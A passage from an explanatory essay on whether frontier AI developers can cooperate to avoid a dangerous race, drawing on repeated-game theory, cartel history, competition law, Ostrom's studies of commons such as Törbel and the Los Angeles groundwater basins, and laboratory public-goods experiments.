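| Askell and colleagues | Choice between being careful and being fast | Companies, users and the public | Depends on how open the companies are | Companies can cooperate if the five factors are favourable |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | Groups that need enough cooperators | Everyone in a group that falls short | How well others are doing | Small groups, low costs and high perceived risk help |
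| Roussel and colleagues | One-off choice by two states | Both states | Relative strength, but not the other's choice | Both pause if losing control costs enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuous competition between two companies | Both companies, through lost profits | Each other's progress, at once or after a delay | Racing at low risk, pacing at high risk, either in between |
| Dasdan | Prisoner's dilemma without enforcement | Everyone | Too little to enforce an agreement | Racing continues |

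Each model's result depends largely on how bad it makes a catastrophe compared with losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues' teams become careful when enmity is low, Roussel and colleagues' states race when *C* is small, and Dasdan's developers race by assumption, under the third condition. The results also depend on what the players give up by holding back. Roussel and colleagues' states lose nothing by pausing together, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies give up growth in profits.

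Whether openness about capabilities adds to the danger depends on the payoffs, on whether AI development has a finishing line, and on how quickly companies learn of each other's progress.

All of the mathematical models assume that the players agree on how large the hazard is. With the cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.2, a company that put the hazard at 0.05 would see no reason to keep pacing, even if its rival put it at 0.25 and was willing to slow down first. An agreement between them would need either a penalty large enough to make the first company comply despite its low estimate or evidence that raised that estimate.

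## Repeated dealings and reputation among a few developers

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange and ask why such an agreement should be hard to enforce. Companies that expect to keep competing have one way to enforce it without a court, because each can make its future restraint depend on what the others do now.

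### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the main result about repeated games the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It applies when the same players repeat a game with no known last round and care enough about the future. Any outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player a higher average payoff than the minimum the others could force on that player. Permanent cooperation qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which one company races every third year while its rival stays careful. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it.

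The simplest strategy that supports cooperation is *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then never again. Let *R* be what each player gets per round when all cooperate, *T* what a player gets by defecting while the others cooperate, and *P* what each gets when all defect. The discount factor, *δ*, says how much a player values the next round compared with the present one. Cooperating forever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Defecting brings *T* once and *P* ever after. Cooperation holds if

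*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the two-company prisoner's dilemma from the first section, *T* is 5, *R* is 4 and *P* is 2, so a discount factor of one-third is enough.

Under grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs submitted by researchers played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. A milder strategy, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Later work showed that tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident changes the pattern. With the payoffs above, each averages 2.75 in the long run instead of 4, however rare the accidents are. Martin Nowak and Karl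 Sigmund found in the early 1990s that a more generous version, which ignores roughly one defection in three, does better in such conditions. AI developers would need some of this generosity, because an honest mistake in testing can look just like a broken promise.

### The fish farms again

Alexander's fish-farm pact collapsed among a thousand farms that could not punish each other. Suppose there are *N* farms, and each one without a filter costs every farm *e* = $1,000/*N* a month. The filter still costs $300, and the farms still earn nothing if they all pollute.

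In a single month, a filter saves its owner *e*, so it pays for itself when there are three farms or fewer. With four or more, polluting is the dominant strategy. In repeated play, *R* is 700, *T* is 1,000 − *e* and *P* is 0, so cooperation holds if

*δ* ≥ (300 − *e*)/(1,000 − *e*)

| Farms | One polluter costs each farm | Gain from defecting for a month | Smallest discount factor | Longest undetected defection that *δ* = 0.9 can deter |
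|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $200 | $100 | 0.125 | 19 months |
| 10 | $100 | $200 | 0.22 | 14 months |
| 1,000 | $1 | $299 | 0.30 | 11 months |

Even with a thousand farms, a farmer only has to value a dollar next month at 30 cents or more today, and nearly every business is more patient than that. The last column assumes the defector pollutes for *k* months before anyone notices, which replaces *δ* in the condition with *δᵏ*.

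The number of farms mainly affects whether anyone notices when one of them pollutes. With five farms, one polluter cuts each neighbour's income from $700 to $500. With a thousand, each neighbour loses a dollar, which they could easily blame on the weather.

The punishment also has to be believable. If one of five farms defects, the other four can carry on as before and earn $500 each, or punish it as threatened and earn nothing. No single farm would gain by ending the punishment alone, but the four would gain by agreeing to call it off, so a defector who expects this has little to fear. A fine on the polluter works better, because the other farms lose no fish by imposing it. With five farms, a fine of more than $100 a month is enough.

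### A prize that ends the competition

Suppose a farm that defects also gets an extra chance, *w*, of winning a prize worth *V* that settles the competition for good. Defecting is now worth 1,000 − *e* + *wV*, followed by nothing. Cooperation holds only if

*wV* ≤ 700/(1 − *δ*) − (1,000 − *e*)

With five farms and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 7,000 − 800 = 6,200. If defecting adds a 10% chance of winning, the agreement breaks down when the prize exceeds $62,000, which is about seven years of clean income for one farm.

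More patience raises the limit on a one-time prize, to $69,200 at a discount factor of 0.99. But a decisive lead in AI would presumably keep paying, and a more patient company also values those later payments more. If the winner gets *M* a month forever, the condition for cooperation approaches *wM* ≤ 700 as *δ* approaches 1. Even the most patient farmers would then stop cooperating for a 10% chance of earning more than $7,000 a month, ten times the normal income.

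Fear of losing makes this worse. If a farmer thinks there is a 10% chance each month that someone else will win first and leave him with nothing, he values the future at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the limit falls from $6,200 to about $2,900. So even a false belief that AI development has a winner-takes-all finish can undo cooperation. It raises the reward for defecting, lowers the value of continued cooperation, and removes the threat of later punishment, because the winner would no longer care what the losers did. But a company that thinks the winner might well lose control of its AI should put a lower value on *V*, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

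### Cheating that nobody can see

Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how companies can sustain an agreement when they cannot see each other cheat. In the summary given in Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a company in a price-fixing cartel notices that its price has fallen but can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has dropped. If the price falls low enough, the members start a price war, then cooperate again. They have to fight these wars even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise somebody would cheat. The better their information, the fewer wars they need to fight over drops in demand. In AI, an unexpectedly strong model could mean that a rival skipped its safety tests or that it found a better training method, and a company that wrongly assumes the tests were skipped starts a race for no reason.

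*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that are each unsure what the other wants and what it is doing. Each advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger lasts as long as either is still advancing. When one stops, the other finds out only after a random delay, and each suspects that the other might never stop. A company can stop first and hope that its rival follows, or both can stop on an agreed date.

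The table applies the formulas to the growth and discount rates that the previous section used for their other model. The hazard is 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster in a year of racing. The percentages in the table are how sure a company must be that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay in learning that a rival has stopped | To stop first | To stop on an agreed date |
|---|---|---|
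| 2 years | 86% | 64% |
| 20 months | 76% | 67% |
| 1 year | 57% | 74% |
| 3 months | 36% | 90% |

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it weakens an agreed stopping date, since a company loses little by racing on until it sees that the other has stopped. A company that was 65% sure its rival was willing to stop would keep to an agreed date if news took two years to arrive, do neither if it took 20 months, and stop first if it took one year. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop on a set date, while a larger improvement would replace it with a better arrangement.

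If news that one company has stopped takes more than two and a half years on average to reach the other, stopping first isn't worthwhile at any level of trust. Even if the news is instant, a company must be at least 29% sure that the other will follow. These thresholds depend on a very high hazard and on stopping being permanent, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they describe any real pair of companies.

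### New entrants and a known last round

Suppose newcomers without filters join the five farms on the lake, and each newcomer costs every farm another $200. With one newcomer, the five members still earn $500 each, and with three they earn $100. With four, they lose money and would do better to close. The members' restraint attracts newcomers because clean water makes the lake more profitable.

Open-weight models make this threat harder to contain because a developer can't take one back after releasing it. The members of an agreement could hardly threaten thousands of users they can't identify, as they could another large company. The members could still keep their lead in whatever needs the largest training runs, so the timing of entry matters a lot.

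Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so everyone defects in it. Players then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending harms cooperation much less. Five farms with a discount factor of 0.9 could cooperate even if each month had an 80% chance of being the last. In a stag hunt, cooperation can survive even a known ending, because being careful is still the best reply to a careful rival in the last round.

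Developers who agreed on when AI would take over their research could therefore be worse off than developers who disagreed. Askell and colleagues point out that the case for a definite endpoint is speculative, and that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. But they also cite work by economists suggesting that such races tend to end with one entrenched leader. A wide lead makes it easier for the front-runner to be careful, while a company that believes it is falling out of the race may be close to its own last round.

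### When the punishment is another race

If companies agree that all of them will race once one does, carrying out that threat creates the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows that this threat, known as grim trigger, can sustain pacing whenever companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, provided that the hazard never rises above an upper cutoff. The threat is not credible above that cutoff because a company would rather slow down than carry it out, but this preference also makes the threat less necessary.

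That solution works in theory because the players never make mistakes. Real companies would need penalties that fall on the offender and can end, such as losing access to shared safety research, chips or government contracts. Customers and staff can impose some of these without agreement among the developers.

### Who can punish a company by walking away

A company deals repeatedly with customers and regulators as well as with rivals. Askell and colleagues argue that these future dealings give a company with a long enough time horizon reason to be careful, as long as customers and regulators can tell how safe its products are, which is hard for most customers.

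Staff know more than outsiders and can see which tests the company skipped. They can also put pressure on it, because a company that needs scarce researchers can't easily replace those who leave. Amodei's story about recruits is an example of this pressure. But confidentiality agreements may stop employees from saying what they know, and those who own shares gain if the company wins.

Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer could charge less to a developer that passes an independent audit. But it needs data on past losses to set a price, and there is none for AI catastrophes. It also can't pay out more than it owns, so the worst outcomes would hardly affect the premium. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from a company that breaks its word, though a government worried about a foreign rival may prefer the supplier that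 moves fastest.

A good record is informative only if a careless company would have found it hard to produce. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones publish a reassuring safety report, the report raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 51%. If 90% of careful developers but only 20% of careless ones would pass an outside audit, passing raises that chance from 50% to 82%. The audit results also have to reach people who can act on them, and promises have to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company broke them.

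Reputation can also work against openness. Askell and colleagues cite a study by Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild as evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation isn't simple. The study found that carmakers with better reputations lost more when they recalled cars, which gives a trusted company a stronger motive to keep a fault quiet.

### What happened to cartels

Cartels offer the longest record of competitors trying to restrain each other without help from a court. Across many studies, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year, others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* reports a similar spread for the 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, but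 about a fifth lasted less than three months and the longest lasted around twenty years.

Cartels collapsed most often because new firms entered the market or members disagreed about how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Cheating, the main concern of the theory, caused collapse only occasionally. Members of successful cartels worked hard to monitor each other, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other or to a third party. In some industries, cartels formed repeatedly and lasted longer each time, as if the members were learning how to run them.

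Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A third had a scheme to compensate members whose sales fell short of their allotted share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since members retaliate most where cheating is already a problem, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that threats alone will hold an agreement together. Changes in market interest rates did not affect otherwise stable cartels, but members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to cooperate. An AI company running out of money might likewise be the first to leave a slowdown.

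These figures come mainly from discovered cartels. According to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%. The rest may have lasted longer or collapsed before anyone noticed them.

AI developers would have a clear advantage over a cartel because they could agree openly and hire inspectors. But monitoring would be harder, since training runs, unlike prices, leave no trail with customers. The cartel record suggests that developers should spend less effort on designing threats and more on deciding in advance how to treat newcomers, how to revise the terms, and what to offer a member that loses ground by complying. An agreement that lasted five years could be useful, but one that lasted only a few months might do little except let the least careful member catch up.

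### What competition law allows

Competition authorities look for the methods that help a cartel last. Neither American nor European competition law has a general exemption for safety, so developers who wanted to slow down together would have to show that their agreement was not a cartel, or get a government to require the slowdown.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not count as a separate benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court replied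 that the Sherman Act did not allow the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to delay new models or cap the size of training runs could look like a limit on output. Shared test methods or joint research on making models safer would be much easier to defend, and a 1993 statute protects registered joint research from triple damages. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made planning harder. Companies can still ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan.

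European Union law is slightly more permissive. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict no more than necessary and preserve real competition. Guidelines from 2023 add a safe harbour for "sustainability" standards. Among other conditions, companies must be free to opt out of the standard or exceed it, and either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share must not exceed 20%. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, but it isn't clear that a slower pace of AI development would qualify. The largest developers' combined share would probably exceed 20%, and customers might well regard a year's delay as a loss of quality.

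The European Commission has also punished an agreement that held back safety-related technology. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it revealed the agreement. Competition law can protect a company that wants to be more careful than its rivals, and relaxing it for anything labelled "safety" would give up some of that protection.

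Developers have several lawful options. Each can decide on its own to slow down. They can send details of their training runs to an independent evaluator that reports only whether each company complied, so rivals don't see their commercial plans. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for a binding rule, even one that would restrict competition, and following a government's rule is not conspiracy. But a company that wants to slow down only if the others do must first tell them so, and that conversation is legally risky enough that it would need good lawyers present.

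## Field studies: how some commons are governed and others fail

Villagers who share a pasture or a canal can make their rules openly, unlike cartels, which have to hide from the law. Some villages have kept their rules for centuries. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared groups like these with others that failed, looking for features the successful ones shared.

Elinor Ostrom relied mostly on other people's fieldwork. Anthropologists, historians and engineers had described thousands of shared resources, but they rarely cited anyone outside their own discipline. Colleagues at Indiana University found references to nearly 1,000 cases, and later to almost 5,000. Ostrom's team picked studies from this collection that were based on long fieldwork and reported how the resource worked, how people used it, which rules they followed and what happened. The team coded these studies on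 a common form, using an early version of what became the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework.

The book covers institutions that had lasted at least a century, groundwater users in California who had changed their rules within living memory, and groups that failed or were fragile. Ostrom chose cases that showed the process clearly, and she says they are not a random sample. Each resource is renewable, lies within one country and supports 50 to 15,000 people who depend on it heavily. She left out cases in which the users could seriously harm outsiders. AI development differs from her cases because most of the people a careless developer could harm have no part in the race.

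### An enforcer who makes mistakes

Hardin proposed coercion to prevent overgrazing. In the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom examines how accurate the enforcer must be for coercion to work, using a game in which two herders share a meadow and each can hold back or overgraze.

| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

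This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a herder gains 1 point by overgrazing, whatever the other herder does. A government agency would solve it by always fining overgrazers 2 points and never fining anyone else.

Now suppose the agency judges each herder correctly with probability *a*. It fines an overgrazer with probability *a* and an innocent herder with probability 1 − *a*. If B holds back, A can expect

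- 10 − 2(1 − *a*) = 8 + 2*a* from holding back
- 11 − 2*a* from overgrazing

Herder A does better by holding back if 4*a* is greater than 3, where *a* is the probability that the agency is right, so the agency must be right more than 75% of the time. The threshold is the same if B overgrazes, because A then compares −3 + 2*a* with −2*a*. An agency that is right 70% of the time is worse than no agency, because both herders overgraze and each also pays an average of 1.4 in fines.

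The threshold depends on the fine. If overgrazing gains a herder *g* and the fine is *f*, the agency must be right more often than ½ + *g*/(2*f*) to deter it. Doubling the fine to 4 lowers the threshold to 62.5%, but also doubles what a wrongly fined herder loses. The formula assumes that the agency fines the innocent and misses overgrazers at the same rate, but these rates can differ. With a fine of 2, an agency that never fined the innocent would need to catch just over half of the overgrazers.

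Ostrom proposes instead that the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. If they split the cost equally, both gain as long as each one's share is less than 10. Either can refuse a bad contract, so neither can end up worse off than with no agreement. Her comparison is a little unfair, since she lets the government's enforcer make mistakes but assumes the herders' enforcer never does. Her stronger argument is that people who use a meadow every day already know how many animals it can feed and who is cheating, while an agency has to pay to find out. AI developers would have less of this advantage, because they can't watch each other's training runs.

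### Cows and hay in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry mountainside in Switzerland. Robert Netting, the anthropologist whose study Ostrom draws on, found documents about land rights there dating back to 1224. Families own their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows, but share the summer pastures, forests and irrigation channels. They have used both kinds of ownership for centuries, so the shared land is not just a leftover from a time before private property.

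Netting thought that common ownership suited land whose yield per acre was low, unreliable and hard to improve. If a family owned one plot of a high pasture, its cows might go hungry in a year when the grass grew on somebody else's plot.

In 1483 the villagers of Törbel founded an association to regulate their shared land. An outsider who bought a plot in the village did not get the right to use the common pasture. A rule written down in 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, a villager who wanted to graze another cow needed enough hay to feed it until spring.

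The rule is easy to enforce. The cows go up the mountain together, and the villagers count them straight away because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official fines anyone who sends too many and keeps half the money. The villagers divide timber by lottery. A forester marks the trees, teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and the households then draw lots for the piles. No household gains by making one pile bigger, because none knows which pile it will get.

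Haller and colleagues compared several parts of Switzerland and found that organisations of commoners had managed alpine pastures and forests for centuries. But according to Ostrom, some Swiss pastures were overused when several villages grazed them without rules that covered all the villages.

### Pumping water under Los Angeles

Nobody knows who first proposed Törbel's rules or who opposed them. Groundwater users in Los Angeles made their rules in the twentieth century, and Ostrom attended some of their meetings while writing her doctoral thesis.

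The basins under the city are reservoirs of sand and gravel. If people pump out more water than the rain replaces, the gravel can compact and, near the coast, seawater can get in. California law encouraged overpumping. Landowners above a basin had a claim to its water, but cities and companies that pumped it for use elsewhere could gain rights by taking it. If they took water openly for five years when there was no surplus, their claim could override the landowners'. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their pumping in court later.

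In Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much groundwater as all the other users combined. For about ten years it behaved like Olson's large property owner, putting floodwater back into the ground at its own expense for everyone to use. It then tried to persuade the others to agree to pump less, and when that failed, it took them to court in 1937.

A state investigation found that the users were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot), but the basin could safely supply only 21,900. Everyone now knew that pumping would be cut, but not whose rights the judge would put first. Ostrom illustrates the judge's choice with rounded figures, in acre-feet a year.

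| | Before the cut | Best ruling | Worst ruling | Equal percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,800 |
| Cities and water companies | 18,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 13,200 |

The two sides had 22,000 acre-feet of water to share whether or not they settled, but a settlement could spare them a long trial and the risk of losing badly. On these figures, if the cities and companies thought their chance of winning was above 40%, they could expect more water from a trial, and would prefer an equal cut only if they cared about the trial's cost or risk.

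Within six months, all but 2 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their use by the same percentage. It helped that one lawyer represented half of the parties. One of the two holdouts later signed, and the other appealed and lost. The judge made the agreement binding in 1944 and appointed a state agency to monitor it, with the users paying two-thirds of the cost.

Agreement was harder to reach in West Basin, which had almost 500 parties and no dominant user. Seawater also threatened the wells near the coast long before those inland. By 1952 users were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, but according to an official report the basin could safely supply only 30,000. Without an agreement, they could expect the court to order them to cut pumping by two-thirds.

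After two years of talks, they drafted a contract that would take effect only once users with 80% of the rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. Like the fish-farm contract that needs 900 signatures, it did not bind anyone who refused to sign. The inland city of Hawthorne refused, kept pumping and saved at least $100,000 while its neighbours bought expensive imported water. The final judgment of 1961 bound Hawthorne too, and its appeal failed.

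The case took 18 years and cost about $3 million. Ostrom's figures imply that water towers with the storage the area needed would have cost about $3 billion. The agreement alone did not save the basin, because it still allowed users to pump more than 64,000 acre-feet a year, over twice the safe amount. The users had to create a new public body that taxed pumping and paid to put more water back into the ground.

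People kept to these agreements. The monitor published how much water everyone pumped each year. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share, the monitor described this at length in an annual report, and the company soon complied. Water users in Central Basin, next door, learned from the other two basins and reached a final settlement within four years of going to court, at a cost of about $450,000.

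The water users struck these bargains under the threat of a court ruling. Pasadena had earlier asked for voluntary cooperation, without success. Users agreed only when they could no longer keep pumping by refusing, and judges then enforced the agreement, even against those who had not signed. Ostrom is right that the users designed the rules themselves, but they did so with the state's backing. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be a regulator ready to impose its own limit if they could not agree on one.

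The threat was not always enough. *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, a blog post that quotes the book at length, describes how San Bernardino County tried the same approach and gave up. Users there never formed an association to discuss the problem, as users in West Basin had. Large users fell out with small ones, and farmers with industry. Voters tried to remove officials in several recall elections, and the lawsuit was suspended in 1974. The post attributes the failure to the attempt to impose West Basin's model from above. That may be right, but the county was also much larger and may have contained several separate basins, so this one case doesn't show which difference mattered.

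### Two irrigation projects in Sri Lanka

At Kirindi Oya, the government had settled poor farmers from different regions, castes and families along new canals. Farmers upstream flooded their rice fields to keep down weeds, leaving little water for those downstream. The police treated water theft as trivial, and nobody monitored the canals. Farmers broke gates and tapped channels, and two young technical staff said they did not intervene because they were afraid of being attacked.

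The Gal Oya project began just as badly. Most upstream farmers were Sinhalese and most downstream farmers were Tamil, and hostility between the two groups was growing. The farmers thought the irrigation officials were corrupt, and the officials did not trust the farmers with water.

A new programme then sent in organisers, mostly graduates who had grown up on farms. After six weeks' training, each went to live and work in the area served by one canal. They helped the farmers form small committees to deal with problems the farmers had chosen, rather than bringing in a ready-made organisation. The organisers also had enough standing for officials to listen to them.

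Farmers began to clear neglected channels, take turns with the water and let more of it flow downstream. Norman Uphoff, a political scientist who worked on the programme, reported that they used water about twice as efficiently as before. The canals, farmers and ethnic divisions had not changed, so this before-and-after comparison is more convincing than one between Gal Oya and Kirindi Oya. The case also complicates the idea that communities do best when outsiders leave them alone, because these farmers needed help to start talking to each other, though they made the rules themselves.

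### The eight design principles

The rules in Ostrom's long-lasting cases differ a great deal, so she looked for more general features that the cases shared. She found eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems.

| Principle | How it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | People who hold back know that strangers won't take what they leave | Buying land in Törbel did not bring grazing rights |
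| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | The rules waste less and seem fair | In Spain, Alicante has a reservoir and auctions its water, while farmers in Valencia, which long had none, take turns |
| Users can help to change the rules | They see what goes wrong and can correct it | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheats expect to be caught, and everyone else can see that others comply | At Alanya in Turkey, the fisher whose turn it is at the best spot notices if anyone else takes it |
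| Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow | A first offender gets a warning without becoming an enemy | Japanese villages punished small offences with a little cash or saké, and the worst with banishment |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Honest disagreements about a rule don't destroy it | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and decides on the spot |
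| Government recognition of the users' right to organise | A rule-breaker can't get the rules overturned by going to the authorities | Alanya's mayor and police accept the fishers' list of places each year |
| Smaller organisations nested in larger ones | People can deal with each problem at the level where it arises | Nine irrigation groups in the Philippines share a river through a federation, and each divides its own water |

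The fourth and fifth principles address a problem that the theory of repeated games leaves unsolved. If catching and punishing cheats requires a sacrifice, people are tempted to leave that to others too. Ostrom found that under good rules, monitoring often takes almost no extra effort. A farmer waiting for his turn at the water is already watching the one before him. He also learns whether his neighbours are keeping the rules, which he needs to know to decide whether to keep following them himself.

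Fifteenth-century records from Castellón, near Valencia, give an idea of how well rules for sharing water could work. About 1,000 farmers each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, and the guards recorded about 200 thefts. Even if the guards missed three out of every four thefts, farmers passed up 97% of their chances to steal. The fines were usually only a few pennies.

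Low fines can backfire. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, cited in the blog post, parents collected their children late from day care more often after the centres began to fine them. The parents may have treated the fine as the price of extra time. A farmer in Castellón could not treat a fine this way so easily, because his neighbours heard about the offence and he still needed their trust.

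Users also forgave each other's violations, which grim trigger does not allow. During the depression of the 1930s, villagers in Yamanoka in Japan secretly cut trees against the rules, and almost everybody knew. The inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary. The villagers tried to take no more than they needed, and the forest survived.

### How well the principles hold up

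Ostrom drew her principles from studies of groups that had lasted, so those groups should be expected to fit them. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that a group needed every item to succeed.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and judged the principles well supported. They split three of the principles in two. They separated the boundaries of the group from those of the resource, because a village may know exactly who is allowed to fish without knowing where the fish go. They also separated monitoring users from monitoring the resource's condition, and rules that suit the place from rules that share costs and benefits fairly.

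Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) studied 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems to find which combinations of principles were associated with success. Clear limits on who belonged to the group mattered more when the resource moved, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as forests. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair balance between what people put in and took out, were important in all three settings.

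These reviews make it unlikely that Ostrom was misled by a few unrepresentative villages, but they can't show how much adding one principle would help a struggling group. Researchers had to rely on case studies written for other purposes, which often don't record whether a principle was present. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a group that is doing well can more easily pay guards and find time for meetings.

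### Who is left out, and how far the lessons reach

A commons can last for centuries and still be unfair. Törbel's rule about winter hay protected the grass but gave the most grazing to families with the most private land. Late marriage and emigration also helped keep the village from outgrowing its land, so part of the burden of keeping it stable fell on those who left. In the Philippines, irrigation groups worked well for their members while many landless people nearby competed for a place in them. The first principle requires a group to exclude outsiders, whether or not the exclusion is fair.

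Ostrom notes that the members of her long-lasting groups also did not differ greatly in wealth, skills, ethnicity or other ways that could divide them. They expected their children to farm the same land, and they cared about their reputations among people they would meet for the rest of their lives. By contrast, an AI company's investors can sell their stakes, and its staff can move to a rival.

Governments can destroy a working system without meaning to. In Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, governments took over village-managed forests to protect them. They could not hire enough foresters, and paid those they had so little that many took bribes. As a result, forests that had been common property became open access.

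In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Joanna Burger, Christopher Field, Richard Norgaard and David Policansky considered whether such lessons could apply to the whole planet. They were hopeful about learning from local successes, but warned that a global commons has far more users, who share fewer customs and less history. Its problems are also connected, so solving one can worsen another. International agreements usually bind only the countries that consent to them, so a reluctant government can hold out for better terms. No world court can overrule it as California's courts overruled Hawthorne.

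They also warned that the world was changing faster, leaving less time to learn from mistakes, and that there is only one globe to experiment on. A village that ruined its pasture could sometimes move, and others could learn from its failure. Alanya's fishers needed more than ten years of trial and error to get their system right, and West Basin's users spent 16 years on theirs. Frontier AI developers would train many new models in that time.

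## Laboratory experiments on shared resources

The farmers at Gal Oya got organisers, committees and a hearing from officials at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from talking to each other. In a laboratory, researchers can give every group the same shared resource, let members talk in only some of the groups, and compare the results.

### Two standard games

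In the *public-goods game*, four people each receive 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Selfish players would give nothing, even over ten rounds, because they know which round is the last.

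The *common-pool game* is closer to Hardin's pasture. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, describes players who divide their tokens between a safe job and a shared resource. A player with *e* tokens who puts *x* of them into the resource earns

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*)*F*(*X*)

Here *w* is the wage per token, *X* is the total number of tokens the players put in, and *F*(*X*) is what the resource yields. In a common version, eight players earn a wage of 5 cents per token, and the resource yields 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents. The group does best by putting in 36 tokens, which earns it 324 cents more than the safe job would. Selfish players put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and the extra earnings fall to 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. Eight herders would keep the same share on Hardin's pasture.

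### Promises and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used this game to compare promises with penalties. Players with 25 tokens each who could not talk earned 21% of the maximum, less than selfish players would be expected to earn. One discussion before play resumed raised this to 55%, although they could not enforce their agreement. Talking before every round worked better still. According to Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, groups that talked before every round came close to the maximum when players had fewer tokens, but not when they had more. Players with more tokens can do more damage by breaking an agreement.

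Other groups could not talk, but each player could pay a fee to fine another. Their earnings rose to 37% of the maximum, but only 9% was left after fees and fines. Groups that talked once and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 93% of the maximum, or 90% after paying for the fines. These groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, since they could choose whether to have fines.

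### Paying to punish

Selfish players would be expected to let others bear the cost of punishment. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would punish when they had nothing to gain by it. Their 112 students played ten rounds of the public-goods game with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new group each round. After seeing what the others in the group contributed, a player could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

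| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
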